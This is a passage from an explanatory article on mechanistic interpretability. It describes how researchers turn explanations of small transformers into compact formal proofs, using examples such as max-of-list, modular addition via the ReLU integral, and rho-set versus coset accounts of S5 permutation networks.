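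Bounding the error is the difficult part because the program must do it without multiplying out the matrices. Gross and colleagues use the fact that softmax depends only on differences between scores, so an error that raises all four scores equally does not change the attention shares. The program therefore only needs to bound how much the errors within one row of the table can differ from each other.

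The "max row-diff trick" provides one. If a is a row of numbers and B is a matrix, the largest difference between two entries of the product aB is at most

|a₁| × (spread of row 1 of B) + |a₂| × (spread of row 2 of B) + …,

where the spread of a row is its largest entry minus its smallest. Computing the spreads once for B is enough to handle every row a, which is why the method is fast.

If a = (2, −1) and B has the rows (0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2), the spreads are 0.2 and 0.3, so the limit is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. The actual product is (0.1, 0), and its entries differ by only 0.1. The limit is much larger because the formula ignores the signs of the numbers in a, and so doesn't account for the two rows largely cancelling.

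The same thing happens on a larger scale in the trained networks. Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and compared several ways of bounding the error that remains in its query-key table after the main pieces are removed. Multiplying out all the matrices shows that errors within a row differ by at most about 1.8. If the program multiplies out only some of the matrices and applies the max row-diff trick to the results, the bound is about 5.7. If it applies the trick repeatedly and never multiplies two full matrices, the bound is about 97.

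The network divides its attention scores by about 5.7 before applying softmax, so the three limits become roughly 0.3, 1 and 17. A token's score rises by 1.24 for each step up in size. An error of 1 could cancel the advantage of being one number larger, which matters only in close cases. An error of 17 could cancel an advantage of almost 14 numbers. Only about 39% of all lists have a largest number at least 14 above each of the others, so a proof that allows for such an error cannot cover most of the remaining lists.

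The max row-diff trick is still much better than using singular values alone. With a low-rank approximation of the query-key table, it gives an average bound of 67.5%, while the simpler method gives 28.4%. For the direct path, the trick gives a bound of 63.3%, while the simpler method certifies only about 57 of the nearly 17 million lists.

### What each loss of tightness pays for

The main results are below. In the growth rates, v is the vocabulary size, k the length of the list and d the width of the vectors. "Low-rank" and "quadratic" are ways of handling the circuits named in each row, and quadratic takes less computation than low-rank. The bounds are averages over the 151 networks.

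| Proof | Growth rate | Estimated operations | Accuracy bound | Circuits multiplied out in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | none; the program runs every list |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | all three |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 | all three |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.349 | all three |
| Low-rank query-key | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 | output-value, direct path |
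| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.633 | output-value, query-key |
| Low-rank query-key and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.610 | output-value |
| Quadratic query-key | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.390 | output-value, direct path |
| Quadratic query-key and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.285 | output-value |

The cubic proof offers the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. It loses less than five points of accuracy, and the list length does not appear in the exponent of its running time, so each extra number in the list no longer multiplies the work by 64.

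Moving from the cubic to the basic sub-cubic proof lowers the accuracy bound by another 25 points. It also cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 16, and doubling the vocabulary makes the proof about four times as long instead of eight. This trade is hardly worthwhile in practice for a network this small, since the cubic proof already runs quickly. The sub-cubic proof is useful as a test of whether the explanation can support a proof when the program has too little computation to check everything directly.

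The low-rank and quadratic proofs save no operations at this size. Every sub-cubic proof takes between 2²¹ and 2²² operations, because with 64 tokens and vectors of 32 numbers, the extra steps cancel the savings. The shortcuts would save operations only in larger networks, and only on the circuits that the program no longer multiplies out.

For those circuits, the drop in the bound depends on how much the researchers reduce the computation. Replacing the full query-key table with its low-rank approximation lowers the bound by less than three percentage points, because one piece describes almost all of the table. The quadratic version reduces the work for that circuit further, so that it grows only with vd, in proportion to the number of weights in the largest matrices. The limit on the error then jumps from 5.7 to 97, and the bound drops from 67.5% to 39.0%. The network is the same in both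 proofs, but the quadratic proof allows too few operations to confirm that the small errors in the four matrices do not add up. Gross and colleagues also tried replacing each of the four matrices with its own simple approximation, but the resulting bound was trivial.

Even a bound of 28.5%, though poor as a guarantee, is far more than the same computation could prove by checking individual lists.

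### What the proofs did not achieve

All of the sub-cubic proofs still contain the term v²d, which comes from the output-value circuit. The researchers found no low-compute way to confirm that the head copies correctly, so the program has to compute the full output-value table every time. This keeps the growth rate of the whole proof at v²d, however little computation the other two circuits need.

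The table is hard to approximate because, to copy tokens, the output-value circuit has to tell 64 of them apart and give each its own answer. The query-key circuit only has to rank tokens by size, which takes a single piece. A table that copied perfectly, with zeros everywhere except the correct entries, would need 64 pieces, but everything passes through vectors of 32 numbers, so at most 32 are available. The networks still make the correct entry the largest in almost every row. Gross and colleagues do not understand how the networks do this, and they connect that gap with their failure to shorten this part of the proof. They suspect that a shorter proof would need a more sophisticated geometric method than the max row-diff trick.

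They also report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight. They had already worked out with ordinary methods that the head attends to large numbers and copies them, and the proofs then showed how much accuracy that account could guarantee at different lengths. People had to design every proof strategy by hand. The successful parts also depend heavily on the network's simplicity. Softmax is its only nonlinear step, and the effect of attention is always a weighted average. Neither the convexity argument nor the matrix tricks covers MLPs.

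## Can a proof cover a network's nonlinear layers?

The proofs about the largest-number network multiply weight matrices together in advance, because several matrices in a row have the same effect as their product. Ten layers of 100 × 100 matrices contain 100,000 weights, but their product has only 10,000 entries, and a proof can use the product instead. With a ReLU step after each matrix, the matrices can't be combined this way, and a proof may have to take account of all 100,000 weights. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* to explain why MLPs are the main obstacle to shorter proofs about small transformers.

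Two neurons are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose one computes x, the other computes −x, and the next layer adds the results. The sum is 0 for every x, so a proof can ignore both neurons. If each neuron applies a ReLU first, the sum is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

Now the first neuron is active when x is positive and the second when x is negative, so the proof has to cover two cases. In principle, 512 neurons could have 2⁵¹² combinations of on and off. Gross agreed with Filan that considering every way the nonlinear steps might interact amounts to running the network on every input.

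### Addition on a circle

Yip and colleagues avoided this for a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, which means it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. The researchers fixed every head to give each number a weight of one half, so the heads only average and the ReLU is the only nonlinear step. After training on 80% of the 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, the network was right on all 3,481.

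Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had already worked out the general method, which they call the "pizza" algorithm. The network represents each number a as the point (cos ka, sin ka) on a circle, where k = 2πj/59. The whole number j is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 58 go round the circle. A network uses several frequencies. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses 12, 18, 21 and 22.

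Averaging the points for a and b gives

½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = r · (cos β, sin β), with β = k(a+b)/2 and r = cos(k(a−b)/2).

The average lies inside the circle, on a line whose angle is half of k(a+b). This half angle is not enough to identify the answer, because pairs with the same answer can have averages in opposite directions. On a clock face, 2 and 4 are at 60° and 120°, so their average is in the direction of 90°. The numbers 8 and 10 are at 240° and 300°, so their average is in the direction of 270°. Both pairs add up to 6 on a clock, since 8 + 10 = 18 and 18 − 12 = 6. Doubling 90° and 270° gives 180° and 540°, which are both the direction of 6.

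In the network, the MLP does the doubling. Its output for one frequency is approximately

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · (cos k(a+b), sin k(a+b)),

and the last matrix turns this into a logit for each possible answer c:

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c)).

The second factor is largest when c is the right answer. The first factor does not depend on c, but it can make all the logits small. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, although the two pairs have different answers.

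No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For 30 and 3, the first factor is only 0.03 at frequency 12. It is 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98 at the other three frequencies, so the network can still compute the answer by adding their contributions. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in such a network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

### What the ReLU layer computes

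Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and showed that it doubles the angle. This brute-force check does not show how the MLP's 512 ReLU neurons do this.

Yip and colleagues found the answer by writing each neuron's weights as waves. Before the ReLU, nearly every neuron computes something close to a single wave,

cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ),

multiplied by a constant. The neuron's output weights follow a second wave, cos(kc + ψᵢ), with the same frequency. The angles φᵢ and ψᵢ are phases, which say how far each wave is shifted. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights.

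The new observation was that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase:

ψᵢ ≈ 2φᵢ.

At frequency 12, a straight line fits the phases with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same relation in a similar network that adds modulo 23, and explains how training produces it. In a simplified model of early training, a neuron's weights grow fastest when ψᵢ equals 2φᵢ, and each training step also moves the two phases closer to that relation.

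With the doubled phase, the neurons of one frequency contribute

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · Σ wᵢ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the logit for c, where wᵢ is the combined size of neuron i's input and output weights. (If cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the sign inside the ReLU changes, but this turns out to make no difference to the integral below.) The phases are spread around the whole circle. With enough neurons, the sum therefore approximates an integral over all phases, and this integral has a simple value:

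∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

To see why, write θ = φ + k(a+b)/2 and X = k(a+b−c). The integral covers a full turn, so it makes no difference where the turn starts, and the limits can stay the same. The integral becomes

∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − X) dθ = cos X · ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ + sin X · ∫ ReLU(cos θ) sin 2θ dθ.

The last integral is zero because the values at θ and −θ cancel. In the other one, the ReLU removes everything outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, which leaves

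∫ cos θ (1 − 2 sin² θ) dθ = [sin θ − (2/3) sin³ θ] = 2/3.

The layer therefore approximates the integral in the same way that rectangles approximate the area under a curve. For given a, b and c, the curve is the expression inside the integral. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the height of the curve at the neuron's phase φᵢ and whose width is wᵢ, suitably scaled. The total area of the rectangles is close to the area under the curve, which is the logit required by the pizza algorithm.

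### Bounding the error for all inputs at once

If this account is right, the layer's error is the difference between the boxes and the area under the curve, and there are standard ways to bound that. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two halves:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The x/2 half contributes nothing to the integral above. It is also linear, so a proof can deal with it separately by using a table with 59 rows and 59 columns. The curve for the other half is

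h(φ) = |cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ).

Calculus shows that the slope of h is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance x from the neuron's phase, the curve therefore differs from the top of the box by at most 2x. Adding up these differences across a box of width w centred on the phase gives an error of at most w²/2. For a width of 0.05, that is 0.00125.

A box may not be centred on its neuron's phase, because the boxes lie end to end around the circle in phase order and the weights determine their widths. If the phase is outside the box, at a distance e from its centre, the limit becomes 2we. A box of width 0.05 whose phase is 0.1 from its centre could have an error of 0.01, eight times the limit for a centred box of that width. The proof adds the limits for all the boxes, then adds wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ| for each neuron to allow for phases that are not exactly doubled.

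This total doesn't depend on a, b or c, because a different input changes the heights of the boxes but not their widths or positions, and the limit on the slope is the same for every curve. One calculation therefore covers all 3,481 inputs and all 59 possible answers. It needs only three numbers for each neuron (its width and two phases), so its running time is proportional to the number of neurons. By comparison, running the MLP on every input takes about 456 million multiplications. Gross's target for a very good explanation, the number of weights plus the number of inputs, is about 135,000 here.

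Yip and colleagues give the error relative to the average size of the integral, which is about 0.85. A relative error of 1 is no better than assuming that the layer always outputs zero, so a bound is informative only if it is below 1. Because h repeats every half-turn, they could combine the boxes from both halves of the circle into one set of narrower boxes, which made the bound smaller. For frequency 12, the relative bound falls from about 0.86 to 0.70.

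| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error, found by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound on the relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds depend on splitting the ReLU. When the researchers applied the same method to the whole ReLU, the bound for frequency 12 was 0.55, which is vacuous because the integral's average size was 0.42. The other three bounds were between 81% and 95% of the average size.

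These figures measure how well the layer approximates an integral. They don't bound the network's accuracy, which is known to be perfect only because the network was run on all 3,481 inputs. To prove an accuracy bound, the researchers would have to show that the right answer keeps the highest logit despite every approximation error, and an error half the size of a typical integral could change the order of the logits. The calculation also leaves out the MLP's bias terms, the paths that bypass the MLP, and the weaker frequencies in each neuron. Yip and colleagues leave these to future work, along with a full description of the network's weights that a program could check in linear time.

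To test whether the account holds more widely, the researchers trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and in another 27 fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. In 78 of the 100 networks without exceptions, the doubled-phase relation had an R² above 0.9 at every frequency. The researchers then computed error bounds for the 358 frequencies in these 100 networks. For 295 of these frequencies, all the measured errors were below 0.1, so the layer was close to the integral. The median bound in those cases was 47% of the integral's average size, and 99% of the bounds were better than assuming zero. The method gives a meaningful bound in nearly every case where the explanation fits, but the explanation does not fit every network that learns the task.

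### Why the boxes work so well

The proved bounds are 11 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. The proof assumes that every box is wrong by as much as its width and position allow, and that all these errors have the same sign. In the real network, some boxes are too high and others too low, and most of the error cancels. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate how much cancels. They tried to allow for regions where the boxes are too crowded or too sparse, but the resulting bounds were too crude.

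Gross told Filan that the researchers can see which phases the neurons have but do not understand why those phases give such a good approximation. Evenly spaced phases would make the small error unsurprising, but at frequency 12 the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, so some gaps are several times as wide as others.

He and colleagues give a partial answer. In their network, they averaged the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ over all neurons with the same frequency, and every average was close to zero. They then analysed an idealised network that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU. In this network, the errors that depend on individual phases cancel completely if the averages for 2φ and 4φ are exactly zero and the neurons have equal strength.

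Their theorem is about idealised weights, so it does not bound the error of any trained network, but it does suggest what one might check in a tighter proof. Computing such an average takes one pass through the neurons, which is little enough computation for a compact proof, although a ReLU would require more of these averages than squaring does.

### The role of the secondary frequencies

The integral also doesn't explain why the network's logits fit the "clock" formula better than the pizza formula. Neel Nanda and colleagues had described the clock algorithm before the pizza algorithm was described, in a similar transformer with ordinary attention. Its logits are proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), while the pizza formula has an extra factor that shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite. Yip and colleagues expected the pizza formula to fit their network better, but its R² was only 0.86, compared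 with 0.98 for the clock formula. When they counted only the |x|/2 half of the ReLU, the pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the clock formula.

The x/2 half, which contributes nothing to the main integral, must therefore be doing something. The explanation is that most neurons also contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. A neuron with a main frequency of 12, for example, has a secondary frequency of 24. The phase of this wave is about 2φᵢ + π, and when it passes through the layer it adds a term proportional to

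−cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c)).

This term helps most where the pizza algorithm is weakest, which is when a and b are nearly opposite. In that case cos(k(a−b)/2) is close to 0 and cos(k(a−b)) is close to −1, so the term raises the right answer's logit. For 30 and 3 at frequency 12, the main factor is only 0.03, but −cos(k(a−b)) is almost 1. If a and b are equal, the term lowers the right answer's logit, but the main factor is then at its largest and more than makes up for this. The logits therefore depend much less on a−b, as in the clock formula. Across the 151 networks, about 84% of neurons have a secondary frequency that is twice the main one.

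Later work also casts doubt on a sharp division between clocks and pizzas. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention. These included trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the two algorithms. In both kinds of network, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. If they are right, the integral may also describe MLPs in networks with learned attention, but they did not test this or prove any error bounds.

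*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the pizza network at a coarser level. A neuron of frequency 15 that is strongly active for one number is also strongly active for numbers about 4 away, since 59/15 is close to 4. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the network combines several such sets, much as the Chinese Remainder Theorem identifies a number from its remainders. This is consistent with the integral, which describes how the neurons of a single frequency produce their contribution.

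### The integral as a symmetry

Gross told Filan that the result depends less on integration than it seems to. Asking about a different answer c shifts the wave in the output weights. If the phases cover the circle evenly, shifting that wave has the same effect as moving every neuron some distance around the circle, and the total over all neurons stays the same. The substitution of θ for φ in the derivation uses this fact. It moves everything that depends on a, b and c outside the integral and leaves a single number,

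∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ.

The proof only needs this number to be positive, because the logit is then highest at the right answer. Whether the number is 2/3 or something else makes little difference. Gross added that the argument hardly depends on which nonlinear function the layer uses.

An experiment by He and colleagues supports this. They trained their network with ReLUs and then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still got every answer right with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ or the exponential function, but its accuracy dropped to about 4% with x or x³, which is what random guessing would achieve with 23 possible answers. The symmetry argument predicts both results, because the integral is positive for the functions that worked and zero for x and x³, where the values half a turn apart cancel.

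Gross hopes that similar arguments will apply to language models. He describes the symmetry as one in which some differences between inputs are irrelevant and the network treats the remaining cases alike. This symmetry also inspired the work on networks trained on other groups. Synonyms might be an example in language, since a network could process many sentences the same way whichever synonym they contain. Researchers would first have to find out which features interact in a language model's nonlinear layers. Yip and colleagues warn that their own approach took much labour and mathematical exploration, and they think it will need automated tools to be practical.

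The details can change even between networks that do the same task. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained MLPs to add modulo 97 with separate input weights for the two numbers. The output phase was the sum of the two input phases, which is the doubled phase when the input phases are equal. But the input weights followed nearly square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, so a proof for these networks would need a new integral and a new error bound.

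Swaroop also trained some of these networks with 30% of the training labels corrupted. They were right on only 0.4% of test inputs, but replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised this to 95.8%. The differences between the trained weights and the ideal waves were therefore large enough to make almost every test answer wrong.

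## Can proofs decide between rival explanations of the same network?

Addition modulo 59 is an example of a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set. One member, the identity, changes nothing it is combined with, and every member has an inverse that undoes it.

The rearrangements of a list, called permutations, also form a group. With the letters A B C D, swapping the first and third gives C B A D, and reversing the result gives D A B C. Reversing first and then swapping gives B C D A, so the order of the two steps matters, unlike in addition. The permutations of five items form the group S5, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 members.

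Two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine permutations in S5 and disagreed about how it works. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that it multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets. Wu and colleagues later tried to turn explanations of these networks into proofs.

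### Matrices or cosets

The network receives two permutations, x and y, and should return their product xy, which means doing y first and then x. There are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. The logit for a possible answer z is

L(z) = c(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)],

where the sum runs over the neurons of a single hidden layer. Each neuron has three lists of 120 numbers: l for the left input, r for the right input and u for the answer. The biases c(z) are another 120 numbers. The dispute is about the pattern in these lists.

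The matrix account relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(x) to each member x of a group so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For addition modulo 12, the matrix for k could be a rotation by k twelfths of a full turn. For S5, it could be the 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges the five entries of a vector. All these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which is irreducible, meaning that it contains no smaller representation. Another irreducible representation, called "sign", assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

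According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them in its ReLU layer, and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace is largest when z = xy, because the matrix is then the identity. In the network they studied most closely, the traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the loss on test inputs by 70%.

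Cosets come from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations in S5 leave the item in place 1 where it is, and they form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. Swapping places 1 and 5 and then applying each of the 24 gives the 24 permutations that move the item in place 5 to place 1. Five such cosets make up S5, one for each starting place of the item that ends up in place 1.

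Stander and colleagues give an example of a neuron that helps to determine whether xy moves the item in place 5 to place 1. This happens if y moves the item from place 5 to some place and x moves it from there to place 1. The neuron's values depend only on those intermediate places:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l(x), if x fills place 1 from this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
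| r(y), if y moves the item in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values cancel only when the places match. If the sum is positive, xy cannot be in the coset, and the neuron lowers the logits of every answer that is in it. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. Together, the 25 combinations of starting place and final place identify the permutation.

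To find out how common such neurons are, the team compared the variation of each neuron's values within cosets with their overall variation in 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the permutations of six items. More than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of these the ratio was below one in a million. The team found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

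Stander and colleagues argue that much of the evidence that a network multiplies matrices is equally consistent with it using cosets. The trace of the 5 × 5 matrix for xyz⁻¹ is the number of items that xy and z send to the same place, which is also the number of these 25 cosets that contain both xy and z. If a network scored answers by counting shared cosets, its logits would follow the trace even though it never multiplied matrices.

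### One list of numbers for the whole circuit

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that both teams had missed. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space, which contains five evenly spaced vectors, one for each place in the list. Every matrix in the representation permutes these five vectors. In the case of four items, which is easier to picture, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron, and each of the 24 permutations rotates or reflects the tetrahedron onto itself. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set.

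In their account, each neuron uses two vectors from the set, one for each input. The circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors (or several neurons that add up to one), which makes 25 pairs for the standard representation. All these neurons also share one direction in the space. Measuring the five vectors along that direction gives a list of five numbers, a(1) to a(5). The neuron for final place i and starting place j computes

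ReLU[a(x⁻¹(i)) − a(y(j))],

where y(j) is the place to which y moves the item in place j, and x⁻¹(i) is the place from which x fills place i. The neuron in the table is the case i = 1, j = 5, with the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4.

Its output weights lower the logit of every z that moves the item in place j to place i, compared with other answers. For a given z, five neurons count against it, one for each starting place. Their total is

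Σ ReLU[a(x⁻¹(z(j))) − a(y(j))], for j from 1 to 5.

As j runs through the five places, p = y(j) runs through them too, in a different order. Writing the sum in terms of p gives

L(z) = constant − Σ ReLU[a(w(p)) − a(p)], with w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

The permutation w measures how far the proposed answer is from the true product. If z = xy, then w is the identity and the sum is zero. With the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, any other w gives a sum of at least 2, a minimum reached when w swaps two neighbouring places. The right answer therefore leads by 2 on all 14,400 inputs.

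Changing x and y only changes which answer gets which logit, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance. A verifier can therefore run the idealised model on one input, measure the correct answer's lead, and use that number for every other input.

A trained network contains several circuits of this kind, based on different representations, and adds their logits. The sign representation has a simpler circuit with two neurons and the biases. If x and y are both even or both odd, neither neuron fires and the biases give even answers higher logits. Otherwise one neuron fires and outweighs the biases, so odd answers get higher logits. The coset account leaves out the biases, although the networks have them.

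Wu and colleagues prove that an individual list of input weights has the new form exactly when it has both patterns the earlier teams had found. Their account adds a description of how the neurons fit together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLUs could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had explained why l and r cancel for products in the coset, but any five different numbers would cancel in the same way. If two of those numbers were 4 and 3.9, the neuron would hardly respond to some products outside the coset, and the network might make mistakes.

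The new account also explains why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, the standard representation multiplied by the sign. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S5 had only 128 neurons.

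### Turning the accounts into verifiers

For m neurons and a group with |G| members, a forward pass takes about m|G| operations, because the network adds up m neurons' contributions to each of |G| logits. Brute force repeats this for |G|² inputs, so the total number of operations grows with m|G|³. With 128 neurons and 120 permutations, that is about 221 million multiplications.

The ρ-set verifier receives labels that assign each neuron a representation and a pair of vectors. It checks that the representation rearranges the vectors, that the neurons share one direction, and that every pair has the same total strength. It then builds the idealised model and computes its margin with one forward pass.

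To bound the distance between this model and the real network on each input, the verifier computes the activations of the hidden neurons in both models, h and h̃, but not all 120 logits. The error in any logit is at most

‖U − Ũ‖ · |h| + ‖Ũ‖ · |h − h̃| + the largest error in the biases.

Here U and Ũ are the output weights of the real network and the idealised model, |h| is the length of the vector h, and ‖U‖ is the largest length among the vectors of weights leading to each answer. The bound holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Computing the activations takes about m operations per input, so the total number of operations the verifier performs grows with m|G|².

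The coset verifier has the same growth rate. It builds its idealised model by averaging each neuron's weights over the cosets. The coset account does not determine how strongly the neurons respond outside their coset, so the verifier uses the weakest total response that occurs on any such input.

### What the failed proofs revealed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different random starting weights. Measured by brute force, the networks' average accuracy rounded to 100%. The coset verifier gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network, because the upper bound on the distance was always much larger than the margin. The biases were one source of error, so they also trained networks without biases, but the accuracy bound was still 0%.

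The ρ-set verifier proved an average of 50.4%. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The saving is smaller than the growth rates suggest, because they leave out constant factors and the verifier goes through all the inputs several times. The advantage should increase for larger groups.

Few networks were near the average. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and close to 0% for about as many others. Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found two ways in which many of them departed from the explanation.

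In some networks, the neurons of a circuit did not share one direction, so different neurons used different lists of five numbers. In others, some of the pairs of vectors had no neuron. In either case, the step from j to p in the derivation above is invalid. The logits then depend on x and y separately, and a forward pass on one input gives no guarantee about the others.

The networks without a shared direction also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Their directions still lay in a two-dimensional plane, and Wu and colleagues have not explained why. They suspect that in the networks with missing pairs, the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as the neurons in a modular addition network approximate an integral.

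All 100 networks had both patterns that the earlier teams had reported. A researcher who checked only for those patterns would have concluded that all the networks worked the same way, and the networks' accuracy would have given no reason to doubt this. The failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to look for differences.

Among the 55 networks with neither departure, the average bound was 91.7%. The researchers identified the departures after seeing which proofs had failed, so they selected these networks partly with hindsight, and the average of 50.4% is a better guide to how well the explanation covers a newly trained network. Coverage was similar for S4, where 48% of the networks departed from the explanation, but much worse for A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five items, where 78% did. The smallest useful ρ-sets for A5 are large compared with the group, and Wu and colleagues found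 that missing pairs are more common in such cases.

They also tried to prove upper bounds on the networks' loss, which depends on how confident the networks are as well as whether they are right. Neither of their two methods gave a meaningful bound. They had designed the verifier to bound accuracy, and they expect a good bound on the loss to need new techniques.

### Reading a bound of 0%

A bound of 95% is strong evidence for the ρ-set account of a network, because a false explanation would be very unlikely to give such a bound with less computation than brute force.

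The 0% bounds for the coset account are much weaker evidence against it because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, their verifier's bounds may be lower than they need to be. For example, the program finds the weakest response of each type of neuron separately and adds the results, but the types may not all respond weakly to the same input. Someone else might write a better coset verifier, but to get a high bound it would probably need information about which values the neurons take on each coset, which is exactly what the ρ-set account supplies.

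A low bound from the ρ-set verifier can also be misleading, because the automated procedure that produces the labels may have missed the right ones. The procedure groups similar vectors together, which Wu and colleagues describe as its most fragile step. They ran the procedure several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound, which is legitimate because the bound is valid whatever the labels.

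A tight bound supports both earlier teams' observations about individual neurons, because in the idealised model each neuron's input weights are constant on cosets and come from a single representation. But the proofs favour the account that specifies how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues report no verifier for the matrix account, which offers no obvious shortcut for checking the ReLU step.

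### Comparison with causal interventions

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by changing the networks and checking whether the effects matched its predictions. On this account, l and r must cancel for products in the coset, so reversing both signs should do no harm, while reversing only one should ruin the network. Their results on 128 networks agreed with these predictions.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group, so the coset account cannot apply to it. The results were still similar.

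| Change to the network | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 | Accuracy, S5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the left and right input weights | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 99.69% | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |
| Add noise with mean 1 before the ReLU | 49.80% | 88% |
| Add noise with mean −1 before the ReLU | 83.17% | 98% |

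The directions of the effects match in every case that Stander and colleagues treated as a test, but the sizes are hard to compare because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time and started from a higher loss.

Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss on S5 from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This result had seemed especially telling, and Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account does not predict it. But the loss also fell in the networks that add modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045. The ρ-set account explains the effect on S5. As in the integral for modular addition, the x/2 half of the ReLU cancels out, so using |x| doubles the useful part of the signal.

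Later work on modular addition complicates the comparison. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* introduces "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that a neuron treats similarly but not identically. These exist even when the modulus is prime, and the paper presents them as a generalisation of the cosets found in permutation networks. If this is right, the interventions may have detected something the two kinds of network share. They still could not distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones, and that difference matters for a proof that checks one member of each coset.

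An intervention whose result contradicts an explanation is strong evidence against it, but a result that fits the explanation may also fit several others. By contrast, a successful proof is more informative than a failed attempt at one. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions and proofs complement each other.

### Later theory of group networks

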